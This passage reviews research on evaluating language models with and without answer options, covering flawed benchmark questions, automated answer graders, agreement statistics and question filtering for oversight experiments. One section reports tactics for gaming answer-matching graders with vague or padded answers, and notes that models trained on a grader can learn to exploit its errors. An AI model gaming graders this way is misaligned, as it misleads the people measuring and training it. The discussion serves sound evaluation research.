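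Ten models averaged 79% on the MMLU sample and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that drop reflects harder distractors, and some must come from questions where the model chose an option as good as the keyed answer. MMLU-Pro also filtered the questions, so the options don't explain the whole drop.

Other repairs had similar side effects. GoldenSwag has far fewer questions with several correct answers than HellaSwag (4% versus 18%), but more in which the options don't fit the grammar of the stem (79% versus 68%). Balepur and colleagues also gave three models TruthfulQA questions and a list of each question's flaws, and asked for corrected versions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new flaw into more than half of the questions.

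On SuperGPQA, the ten models scored 45% on questions with at least two flaws and 57% on the others. Poor writing may have confused the models, or difficult topics may be harder to write about clearly. The comparison can't separate these explanations. But when the researchers removed all questions with at least two flaws from the 12 sets, some models moved by two places in the overall ranking, a larger shift than when the same number of questions were removed at random.

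### Three options, four or ten

Most testing research suggests that three options are enough. Rodriguez (2014) summarises a 2005 meta-analysis of 27 articles, which found that cutting questions from five or four options to three had, on average, little or no effect on their difficulty, how well they separated strong from weak students, or the reliability of the test. Tarrant and colleagues report from the meta-analysis that going from four options to three made questions slightly easier (by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1) and raised reliability by 0.02. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes the meta-analysis's explanation that "in most cases, only three are feasible".

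Tarrant and colleagues simulated the effect on their own exams by removing the least popular distractor from each question and randomly reassigning the students who had chosen it to the remaining options. Average scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. The guessing formula predicts a rise of almost four points for students who average 66% with four options. The simulated rise was smaller because few students had chosen the removed distractors. The simulation assumes that those students were guessing.

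Later studies compared three-option questions with four- or five-option ones on real exams. *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items* reports that three-option questions were two points easier on one medical subspecialty exam and no easier on another. With three options instead of four, the share of distractors that didn't work fell from 51% to 37% on the first exam and from 63% to 46% on the second. In *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, final-year medical students averaged 37.7 with three options and 36.5 with five, a difference that was not significant.

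Some results favour more options. The same paper cites a study by Rogers and Harley in which high-school students averaged 20.4 on a three-option mathematics test and 17.8 on a four-option one, a significant difference. One possible reason is that mathematics has plenty of distractors, since each common calculation error produces a different wrong number. *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index* cites a 2017 study that found four-option questions more reliable than three-option ones, but warns that adding a fifth option makes it more likely that one of the distractors won't work.

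*More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) reports that psychology students scored higher with three options than with four, even after correction for guessing. Removing options that nobody chose could not have produced this result. Either the extra options misled some students, or the two classes, which took the course in different semesters, differed in some other way.

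The number of options matters less than how many of them an answerer can rule out. Someone who doesn't know the answer has a 25% chance of guessing it from four options if they can't rule any out. If they can rule out seven of ten options, they guess among three and have a 33% chance. The ten-option question is easier for this person even though its chance level is only 10%. Correcting for guessing makes the comparison worse, since their corrected scores would imply that they know 26% of the answers on the ten-option test and none on the four-option test.

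Schools mainly want a reliable test that students can finish quickly, and three options suit this. Oversight researchers have an additional reason to keep a fourth good option, because the chance that two guessing experts both match the key then falls from one in nine to one in 16. But a debate uses only one distractor, so a specialist writing debate questions should make sure that each has one distractor as good as 19E before working on the others.

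## Grading answers given without options

Removing the options from a question stops people from ruling out distractors, but someone then has to decide whether each written answer is right. For example, a special relativity question might ask, "A particle's kinetic energy is half its rest energy. What is its speed, as a fraction of the speed of light?" The answer key is √5/3, but physicists might also write √(5/9) or "the square root of five, divided by three". A good grader accepts all three forms and rejects 1, which comes from Newton's formula for kinetic energy, and 2/3, which appears halfway through the correct calculation.

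Researchers use four main kinds of grader, listed here from the strictest to the most lenient. Each returns a pass or a fail.

| Grader | Input | Accepts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | Key, final answer | √5/3 only | Fails a right answer in a different form |
| Rule-based check | Key, final answer | √5/3 and √(5/9) | Fails a right answer written in words |
| Reference matching | Question, key, response | All three | Passes a vague answer, or fails a right one that the key omits |
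| Model without the key | Question, response | All three, if it can solve the problem | Passes 2/3 because the working looks plausible |

An exact string match compares characters, usually after converting the text to lowercase and removing extra spaces. A rule-based checker finds the final answer in the response, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it equals the key numerically or algebraically. In reference matching, a language model decides whether the response and the key mean the same thing, and it can often do this even when it couldn't answer the question itself. A model grading without the key has to work out the answer or find a mistake in the response.

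How strict a matcher is depends partly on its instructions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) has its matcher ignore only differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing and reject all synonyms, which makes the matcher almost as strict as a string match.

Graders also need a rule for rounding. A fourth physicist might round √5/3 to 0.745. The graders in Chandak and colleagues' study, described below, allowed an error of 1%, so they would have accepted even 0.75. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, did not accept matches that depended on excessive rounding, such as 0.18 for a key of 0.175. A question writer can avoid the problem by stating how many significant figures the answer needs.

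### Why rule-based checkers fail right answers

Rule-based checkers rarely pass wrong answers, but they fail many right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic graders, mostly ones used to train models. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers passed were right, but the checkers failed 7% to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, they failed 42% to 65% of right answers. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most of these mistakes to differences in language, formatting and notation, especially where the answer key or the response contains ordinary words.

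A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more, which is a serious fault if the question asks for an exact count.

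Someone who writes answers in sentences will lose more marks to a rule-based checker's mistakes than someone who writes formulas, so the checker could make non-experts look worse than a model with the same knowledge.

*General-Reasoner* (2025) compares a rule-based checker with a language model that its developers built for grading. Out of 50,000 responses that another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had judged correct, the rule-based checker passed 22% and the grading model 79%. The difference was largest for list or text answers. Gemini may have accepted some wrong answers, and the sample includes only responses it accepted, so it doesn't measure how often either grader passes responses that Gemini would have failed.

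Multiple-choice responses can also be hard to grade, because a program must find the chosen letter in whatever the model writes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) first used a program that misread long responses. Correcting it changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points.

Some researchers use two graders in sequence. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a string match first checks the answers to search questions, and a language model grades only those that fail. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) uses the same order for mathematics, starting with a rule-based checker. This order makes sense because the answers the first grader passes are nearly always right. The second grader recovers right answers in unusual forms, and any additional false passes come from this step.

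### Scott's pi

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with ones they trust, usually from people. The simplest measure is the share of responses on which the two agree, but a useless grader can score well on it. If people judge 70 out of 100 responses to be right, a grader that marks every response right agrees with them 70% of the time.

Scott's pi (π) corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Let p be the share of responses that people pass, q the share that the grader passes, and Pₒ the share on which they agree. Then:

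Pₑ = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)²

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose people pass 70 out of 100 responses, and a grader passes 68 of those 70 and 12 of the 30 that people fail. Both pass 68 responses and both fail 18, so their observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.86. Their average pass rate is 0.75, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and Scott's π is (0.86 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.63. A grader that passes everything agrees with people on 70 responses, so Pₒ is 0.70. The average pass rate is then 0.85, which makes Pₑ 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Because Pₒ is lower than Pₑ, π is negative, at −0.18.

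The formula for Scott's π has the same form as the correction for guessing. A grader that can evaluate 60% of responses and tosses a coin for the rest will agree with people 80% of the time. If people and the grader each pass half of the responses, π is 0.6, which is the share of responses the grader can evaluate.

Chandak and colleagues prefer π to Cohen's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the grader's and the human's separate pass rates. For a given level of agreement, kappa rises as the grader's pass rate moves away from the human's, so it can overrate a lenient grader. The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. In the first example, kappa and π are both 0.63.

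### Grading with and without the key

Chandak and colleagues first compared graders on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics questions whose answers a rule-based checker can verify. The responses came from Qwen2.5-7B, which got about half of them right. The graders' agreement with the checker depended more on having the answer key than on model size. With the key, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a π of 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the key but only 0.72 without it. Since half of the responses were right, these values mean that the graders with the key disagreed with the checker on one or two responses in 100, and DeepSeek-V3 without the key on about 14.

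The standard in this comparison was a rule-based checker, and such checkers sometimes mark correct answers wrong. If this one had done so for a tenth of the correct answers, a perfect matcher would have disagreed with it on about six responses in 100, and π would have been about 0.88. The actual figures were much higher, which suggests that the checker and the matchers both graded nearly all the responses correctly, unless they made the same mistakes.

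Rule-based checkers can't grade most of the answers in GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so two of the researchers graded responses by hand. They compared 800 MMLU-Pro responses and 792 GPQA Diamond responses from four models with the answer key, using web searches and calculators. The analysis covers only the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer.

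On these questions, the larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Models grading without the answer key did clearly worse. For the two frontier models the researchers examined, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked correct.

The human graders also had the key, so they were doing the same task as the matchers. If the key is wrong and a response is right, a person and a matcher will both fail the response, and a model that passes it without seeing the key will appear to be wrong. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain most of the false passes on GPQA Diamond, because two experts had independently given the keyed answer to every question. But the study shows only that a model can replace a person in comparing answers with a key, which is different from deciding whether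 the answers are true.

A model that grades without the answer key is in much the same position as the judge in an oversight experiment. It tends to accept wrong answers, which is the weakness debate is meant to correct, so it is a poor choice for scoring the experiment.

Results for one matcher don't carry over to another. Chandak and colleagues found that older models were poor at matching. Gupta and Joshi cite results for a language-model grader that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH problems and failed 16.2% of right ones. Another grader passed only 2% of wrong answers but failed 39% of right ones.

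Chandak and colleagues compared the total cost of testing 17 models in both formats and found that reference matching cost about the same as multiple choice or less, even when a large model did the matching. Models write longer responses when they see options. They often solve the problem first and then, if their answer isn't listed, start again or go through the options one by one.

### A panel of graders

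Chen used five language models from different developers to grade answers to GPQA Diamond questions without options. Each model compared the answer with the key, and the majority decided the grade. Because no model graded its own answers, the number of votes could be even, and a tie counted as wrong. Cohen's kappa for the ten pairs of graders ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. Chen did not compare the panel with human graders.

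The voting rule made a large difference to Chen's main measure, the share of questions that all 18 tested models got wrong. There were 10 such questions out of 79 when a pass needed a majority of graders, 19 when it needed all of them, and three when it needed only one. This measure is unusually sensitive because a single false pass among 18 answers removes a question from the count. Average accuracy should vary less, but anyone building a set of questions that no current model can answer will face the same sensitivity to the voting rule.

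Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are right, since they may share the same weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier models used as graders provide about as much information as two independent votes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several graders can't remove an error they all make, such as marking a correct answer wrong when the key omits it. Having a specialist check a few dozen verdicts would probably be more useful than adding another model.

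### Answers written to pass the matcher

An answerer who isn't sure might try to get past a matcher by being vague. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on an MMLU-Pro question about the light emitted by doubly ionised lithium, whose wavelengths are nine times shorter than hydrogen's. A model told to be vague when unsure wrote that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number". Lithium's atomic number is 3, so a lenient matcher could work out the factor of nine itself and give the answerer credit.

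Khatore and colleagues tested three tactics on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro: vague responses with several candidate answers, padded responses, and responses that gave the right answer first and contradicted it later. Two models wrote the responses and four matchers graded them. In most cases the tactics lowered the scores. The main exception was Gemma-2-2B, a small matcher that gave far higher scores on GPQA Diamond than the others and sometimes passed every response in a group. Researchers could detect a matcher like this by asking it to grade the question set's distractors, all of which it should fail.

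Vague responses gained credit less often under pass-or-fail grading than under scores between 0 and 1. On GPQA Diamond, they turned a fail into a pass on at most 9% of questions, but raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions when the matcher could give partial credit. Part of this difference arises because a rise of 0.1 counted as a success under partial credit.

The tactics were also crude, because they used the same instructions for every question and did not adapt to the matcher. Gupta and Joshi's survey shows that models can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes when developers train them on its verdicts, so a matcher that is good enough for measuring accuracy may not be good enough for training. Chandak and colleagues, who did not test such tactics, suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

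### Questions with several right answers

Reference matching works only if the key covers every right answer. Yeadon and colleagues found a question about metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The key uses 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, and reference matching would mark answers based on it wrong.

If a question has only a few right answers, the key can list them all. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the matcher one grading prompt for questions with a single correct answer and another, containing a set of correct answers, for questions with several. A person who labelled a sample of the responses agreed with the matcher on 98.0% of those to single-answer questions and 99.3% of those to questions with several answers.

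Some tasks have too many right answers to list, so it is better to verify an answer than to match it to a reference. Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a network in which the shortest route between two points has a given length. A program can measure that route. Comparing the answer with one reference network would reject most right answers, and it can be hard to tell whether two networks are the same if their points have different labels. Researchers can also verify computer programs by running them on test cases.

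Legal answers are even harder to grade, because a good answer may reach a different conclusion from the reference. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading in law, finds that task-specific rubrics do the most to improve agreement between automatic and human graders, but that no rubric-based grader yet resists manipulation. A specialist has to decide what each rubric should reward, which reduces the savings from automatic grading.

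### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Grading only the final answer doesn't show how the answerer reached it. Yeadon and colleagues measured how often models reach a right answer through faulty steps, using the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They started with 228 questions and kept the 178 without images. Of these, 144 had exact answers, and 99 of those required several steps of physical reasoning. The researchers set aside nine to test their labelling method and dropped 11 more that were badly posed or had more than one defensible answer, leaving 79.

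GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions in total. Of these, 130 had the right answer and no errors, 24 had the right answer but at least one false step, and 83 had the wrong answer.

About 16% of the right answers (24) included a false step, but in 22 of them the answer didn't depend on it. Eight of these steps were in lines of reasoning that the model later abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors that left the answer unchanged. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument. In one, the question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player attaches a mute. The model answered "down" because the vibration gets weaker, but that is a change in amplitude. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass.

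On these questions, a right answer was strong evidence of an essentially sound argument. The exact figures are uncertain because reasoning is much harder to label than answers. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models labelled all of them by debating each other. On the solutions both groups labelled, they agreed about the final answer 96% of the time and about whether there was an error 79% of the time. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only about half the time. The lead author settled 16 of the 24 cases. Questions with four options would probably produce more right answers without a valid argument.

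Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight models to look for errors in the solutions, with and without the answer key. With the key, the models flagged a larger share of the solutions with wrong answers, by 30 percentage points on average. The key did not improve detection on the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, where the average share flagged fell by eight points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

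The overall score is therefore a misleading measure of how well the models check reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed solutions that a model flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. It rose from 64% to 80% when the models had the answer key. Flagging every solution whose final answer differs from the key, without reading the steps, would have scored 89%. An oversight experiment that tests whether a judge can follow an argument should not give the judge the key.

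A wrong key did more harm than no key. When the researchers gave seven of the models a solution's own wrong answer as the certified key, the share of these solutions that the models flagged was 66 points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. When the false key contradicted sound solutions, the models flagged these solutions far more often, and in 83% of the additional flags they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

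Wrong keys also occur in real question sets. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 keys they reviewed closely to be wrong or physically impossible, and reported them to the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about seven percentage points, and the rate may differ in other subjects or for simpler questions. Fourteen of the 79 questions in the study needed a corrected key. With the original keys, even a perfect matcher could have marked right answers wrong on 18% of the questions, whereas the matchers on MATH disagreed with the rule-based checker on only one or two responses in 100. For questions this hard, researchers would gain more from having a second specialist check the keys than from finding a better matcher.

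## Which topics and questions survive without options

Reference matching needs a question with one correct answer, and many expert questions have one only because of their options. Without the options, the stem may not specify how detailed the answer should be, which alternatives a "best" explanation should be compared with, or which of many possible answers the writer had in mind. Such a question is underspecified, so experts can give different answers that are all correct.

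Without options, a correct answer can be less detailed than the key. One biology question in MMLU-Pro asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The keyed option lists six, including the nuclear membrane and mitochondria. Someone who hadn't seen the options might answer "the nucleus and mitochondria" and be right. But Chandak and colleagues told their matcher to pass a response only if it covers everything in the key. Extra detail was acceptable, so "Labrador" would match a key of "dog", but not the reverse.

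### Three cases

| Question | Answer key | Other defensible answers without options |
|---|---|---|
| Five identical, non-interacting particles of spin 3/2 share a one-dimensional box. The lowest possible energy of one such particle alone in the box is E. What is the lowest total energy of the five? | 8E | None |
| Which of these best explains why penicillin kills growing bacteria? | It blocks the enzymes that cross-link the cell wall | The cell wall weakens; the cell bursts |
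| Mice that lack a certain gene are unusually heavy. Which of these experiments would best test whether the gene affects weight through the brain? | Remove the gene from brain cells only, and weigh the mice | Restore the gene only in the brain cells of mice that lack it, and weigh them |

The calculation question can be asked unchanged without options because its stem contains everything a physicist needs to solve it. The options 5E, 19E and 55E were only distractors.

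The question of how penicillin kills bacteria becomes ambiguous without options. Distractors such as stopping the cell from making proteins, damaging its DNA or puncturing its membrane show that the question is about which part of the cell the drug attacks. If they are removed, one biologist may name the enzymes penicillin inhibits, another the weakened wall and a third the bursting cell. All three answers describe the same chain of events, but a matcher comparing them with the answer key would probably mark the third wrong.

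The mouse question has several good answers. Removing the gene from brain cells shows whether losing it there is enough to make mice heavy. Restoring it only in the brain shows whether having it there is enough to prevent the weight gain. Specialists could reasonably prefer either experiment. "Best" has a clear meaning if only one of four listed experiments changes the gene in the brain alone. Without a list, each answerer compares only the experiments they can think of. Chandak and colleagues point out that a question gets easier to answer as its number of right answers grows. Removing the options could therefore make this question easier to answer and harder to grade.

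### Filtering existing questions

Researchers who convert a multiple-choice set usually start by discarding questions that depend on their options. *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (2024) used a language model for this, and later studies gave their models more explicit rules. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) rejects stems that contain "which of the following" or "EXCEPT", and questions that ask what "best explains" something. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) also rejects questions with options such as "all of the above".

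A question's wording doesn't reliably show whether it will work without options. "Which of the following is the capital of Estonia?" needs only a trivial edit, whereas "Why does penicillin kill growing bacteria?" doesn't mention options but is still ambiguous. The presence of numbers isn't a reliable sign either. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which used GPT-5.2 to screen 4,958 medical questions, reports that questions containing numbers were often hard to classify.

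*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) used a simple text search to remove stems that referred to the options or did not end in a full stop or question mark. This removed another 37% of the questions from a collection that other researchers had already screened for free response. Many of the remaining questions were impossible to grade as free text, partly because the study did not use a language model as a grader.

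Chandak and colleagues used a model and human reviewers to select MMLU-Pro questions that can be answered without options. DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions from 1 to 10 on this criterion, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8. Questions with numerical answers passed more often, so the remaining set leaned towards engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry. To correct for this, the researchers drew a sample of 800 questions balanced across subjects.

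Two of the researchers then rated each question from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had a single right answer. A question survived only if both gave it at least 4 on both scales. They also rated all of GPQA Diamond, without first using a model to filter it.

| Filter | Questions before | Questions after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search on MMLU-Pro (*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*) | 12,032 | 7,130 | 59% |
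| Model rating on MMLU-Pro (Chandak and colleagues) | about 12,000 | 5,500 | 46% |
| Two people, on a sample that had passed the model rating | 800 | 493 | 62% |
| Two people, on GPQA Diamond | 198 | 126 | 64% |

The model rating removed more than half of MMLU-Pro, and the two people then rejected 38% of the questions they sampled from those the model had passed. If they had rejected the same share of all 5,500 questions that the model passed, about 3,400 would have survived, or 28% of the original set. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the balanced sample had a smaller share of the numerical questions that tend to survive.

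Balancing the sample did not preserve the mix of subjects. Questions on law, psychology and history were much rarer among the 493 remaining questions than in the original set, and the final mix leaned towards science and engineering.

GPQA Diamond lost 72 questions, just over a third, when filtered for questions that work without options. Both expert validators had answered all 72 correctly when they could see the options. Agreement between experts on a multiple-choice question is therefore weak evidence that the question has only one correct answer without its options.

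The filter is also fallible. The two researchers spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each Diamond question, including time to grade the models' responses. They discussed their disagreements about Diamond, but they acknowledge that some questions require subject expertise to judge. Outsiders have particular trouble telling whether an answer is unique, because they would need to know what else a specialist might say. The metal-fatigue question that Yeadon and colleagues rejected looks like an ordinary calculation to anyone who doesn't know that engineers use two conventions. The 126 questions that passed the filter probably include a few like it.

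### Sets written for short answers

Question writers can avoid conversion by making the stem specific from the start. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Every question had to have a "single, indisputable answer" that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was unacceptable because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, so the writer had to ask "which city" or "which company". "When" had to become "what year" or "what date".

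A language model checked draft questions for problems such as missing units and sent faulty ones back to their writers. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers matched. According to Chandak and colleagues, BrowseComp's question writers, whose questions test how well models search the web, were also told to ask for single, short, indisputable answers that would not change.

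These rules reduced ambiguity but did not eliminate it. When a third person answered 1,000 of the finished SimpleQA questions, 2.8% had real faults. One common fault was asking for the distance between two cities without saying whether to drive or fly. One question asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown it in two years.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later found more problems. After reducing SimpleQA to 1,218 questions, mainly by removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they removed another 145, or 12%, because the questions were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. The 12% can't be taken as the error rate of the original set, because the researchers had earlier favoured questions that three models all got wrong according to the key, and such questions are more likely to have a faulty key.

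Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that 24% of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest have exact answers. The split is similar in physics, where 81% of the text-only questions that Yeadon and colleagues considered had exact answers.

The set's rules excluded most open-ended questions. Reviewers were instructed to discard requests such as "Explain why..." by scoring them 0. Numerical answers could have at most two or three decimal places. Law questions needed a date, and writers could add phrases such as "as of 2024", which SimpleQA banned as contrived.

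Each format also had its own difficulty test. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if every test model got it wrong, but they could submit a multiple-choice question even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Text-only questions had six test models. If all six guess among five options, there is a 74% chance that at least one is right and a 34% chance that at least two are. Allowing one model to be right therefore keeps many good questions, but the test would still reject about a third of the five-option questions on which every model has to guess.

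Phan and colleagues explain that it is hard to write questions about frontier research that have a single verifiable answer. Some contributors therefore used multiple choice to ask for the most plausible of the listed answers. One computer science question defines a "well-behaved" class of graphs, or networks, and asks which of five classes qualifies. Without the options, the question has endless right answers, because any part of a well-behaved class is also well-behaved under the definition. A study that keeps only exact-answer questions to prevent guessing, as Yeadon and colleagues' did, also loses questions like this one.

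### Repairs and their costs

Specifying units and precision is the easiest repair. The first audit of Humanity's Last Exam found that reliance on rounded numbers was a common source of imprecision. Adding a range of acceptable answers to the key can also fix this without changing the stem. For a SimpleQA Verified question about the longitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is correct, since a city has no single longitude. When Haas and colleagues added such ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4, apparently because the old keys were more precise than some questions justified.

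Instructions about the form of an answer can also make it easier to guess. A chemistry question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the types of three reaction steps and specifies the notation. The notation makes the answer easy to grade, but it also reveals that each of the first two steps is either "con" or "dis".

Rewriting the stem can make the penicillin question work without options. "Which step in building the bacterial cell wall does penicillin block?" has one answer, cross-linking. But the new stem reveals that penicillin attacks the cell wall, which is what the original question tested. The rewritten question tests more detailed knowledge, and the original non-expert scores no longer apply.

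A language model can do the rewriting, but it usually needs to see the answer so that the new stem still fits the key. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite underspecified questions with the answers provided. A classifier then rated between 64% and just over 86% of the rewritten questions as fully specified, depending on the conditions. The same classifier had flagged the original questions, so its ratings are weaker evidence than a specialist's would be.

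*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) also showed its rewriting model the answer, with instructions never to reveal it. Models given background material that omitted the answer scored almost nine points higher on average on the rewritten questions than on the originals. The gain may come from clearer wording, but it may also come from hints, since the rewriter knew the answer. A more specific stem can easily become a hint, as in the penicillin example.

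Listing several accepted answers keeps the question's original wording and works well if the list is short and complete. A specialist could list "blocks cross-linking", "weakens the cell wall" and "makes the cell burst" for the original penicillin question. But the specialist has to check every answer, and nobody could list every sound experiment for the mouse question in advance.

A rubric suits the mouse question better. It could give credit for changing the gene only in the brain, comparing the mice with suitable controls and measuring their weight. But a rubric produces a score, so the experimenter has to decide what score counts as right before measuring a judge's accuracy. A different threshold could change which of the judge's decisions were correct.

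### What the surviving questions test

The questions that survive most easily without options ask for a calculation or a fact. More than 80% of SimpleQA's answers are dates, people, numbers or places. Haas and colleagues' classifier flagged only 3.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified as possibly requiring reasoning, such as calculating the difference between two dates. Even in a harder set, a question with an exact answer may not be demanding. Some of the exact-answer physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues discarded only asked for the exponents in little-known theories.

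Factual questions are a poor fit for many oversight experiments. Every answer in SimpleQA had to have sources from at least two websites, so a non-expert with a search engine may not need a model's help. Calculations are more useful because a judge may be unable to do them or find the answer online, but can still try to follow an argument about each step.

The filters mostly remove questions about choosing between explanations, designing experiments and weighing evidence. Supervisors are likely to need help with these tasks because they can't check the result against a known value. Multiple-choice versions of the questions test only part of this expertise. A biologist who can pick the best of four experiments may not be able to design one, and the answer key may depend on which three alternatives the question writer included.

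Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *In-Place Feedback* how the filter can shape later research. They compared two ways for an expert to correct a model: editing its response directly or replying with comments. Their automated tests used the surviving GPQA and MMLU-Pro questions, and another model that knew the answer stood in for the expert. The human experts they recruited corrected summaries, which have no single right wording. Editing did better in both parts, which is stronger evidence than the filtered questions alone could have provided.

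A change in the mix of questions can also change an oversight result. Suppose debate raises judges' accuracy by 20 points on calculation questions and by five points on explanation questions. In a set with equal numbers of each, the average gain is 12.5 points. If filtering leaves four calculation questions for every explanation question, the average gain rises to 17 points, although neither the judges nor the debates have improved.

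Researchers can check for this by running the multiple-choice version of the whole set and reporting results separately for questions that survive the filter and those that don't. GPQA Diamond is small enough that only a large difference between the two groups would be visible. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about nine points for the 126 questions that survive and 12 points for the other 72.

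## The same questions asked with and without options

Language models score lower when they answer the same questions without options. In the studies that have measured this, average accuracy fell by 15 to 31 percentage points. A drop can mean that a model had been guessing or relying on the options. But the question may also be ambiguous without its options, or the grader may have rejected a correct answer, and in those cases the drop is not evidence about what the model knows.

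### Four comparisons

Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on the 126 GPQA Diamond questions that two of the researchers had judged suitable for free response. A matcher graded the written answers against the answer key. Without options, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best model scored 60%.

Chen also used GPQA Diamond but removed the options without first discarding ambiguous stems. The comparison covers 79 questions and the 11 models that answered them in both formats. A panel of five language models graded each written answer by vote. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

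In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web on 150 five-option questions, which a language model had written from one day's BBC News reports in six languages. The chatbots scored 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three models graded the answers. All three graders agreed on 94.7% of the answers.

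*From Small to Large* (2026) reports the largest drop in accuracy, based on 12 models answering 2,576 questions from three medical question sets. Accuracy was 31.3 points lower without options, and all 12 models did significantly worse. Including a fourth set reduces the drop to 25.4 points, but on that set the models chose among the same three verdicts in both conditions, so it barely tests the effect of removing options.

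### Changes in ranking

Several models changed rank between the two formats in Chandak and colleagues' study. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on the filtered GPQA Diamond questions, and Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro. Small proprietary chat models, such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose. The matcher is unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers repeated the grading with three different matchers and found no significant changes in the ranking.

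The six chatbots in the news study ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever model graded them. But six chatbots are a weak test of whether rankings hold across formats, and they were not all ranked on the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro's results cover only 100 of the 150 questions and none in Hindi, the language in which every chatbot did worst in the study's main two-week test.

Guessing brings scores closer together without changing their expected order. A real change in ranking therefore means that some models gain more from the options than others, or that some write free responses that fit the answer key better.

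### How much guessing explains

The guessing formula predicts a model's multiple-choice score from its free-response score, assuming the model guesses on every question it can't answer without options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* subtracts this prediction from the actual multiple-choice score to measure what a model gains from the options beyond lucky guesses. The table applies this calculation to three of the comparisons above. Its last row assumes that the drop of more than 20% is in percentage points.

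| Comparison | Number of options | Score without options | Predicted score with options | Actual score with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, average of 11 models | 4 | 51% | 63% | 66% |
| Chen, best model | 4 | 77% | 83% | 91% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, average | 5 | 71% | 77% | 87% |
| Chandak and colleagues, best model | 4 | 60% | 70% | Over 80% |

Guessing could account for 12 of the 15 points that Chen's models lost on average, and 79 questions are too few to distinguish the other three points from random variation. In the other rows, guessing accounts for half the drop or less. It can't explain the medical result either, because those questions have at least four options, so guessing would add at most 25 points even for a model that knew nothing.

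The prediction assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. If distractors mislead it on some questions, those losses can hide some of what it gains from having options on others.

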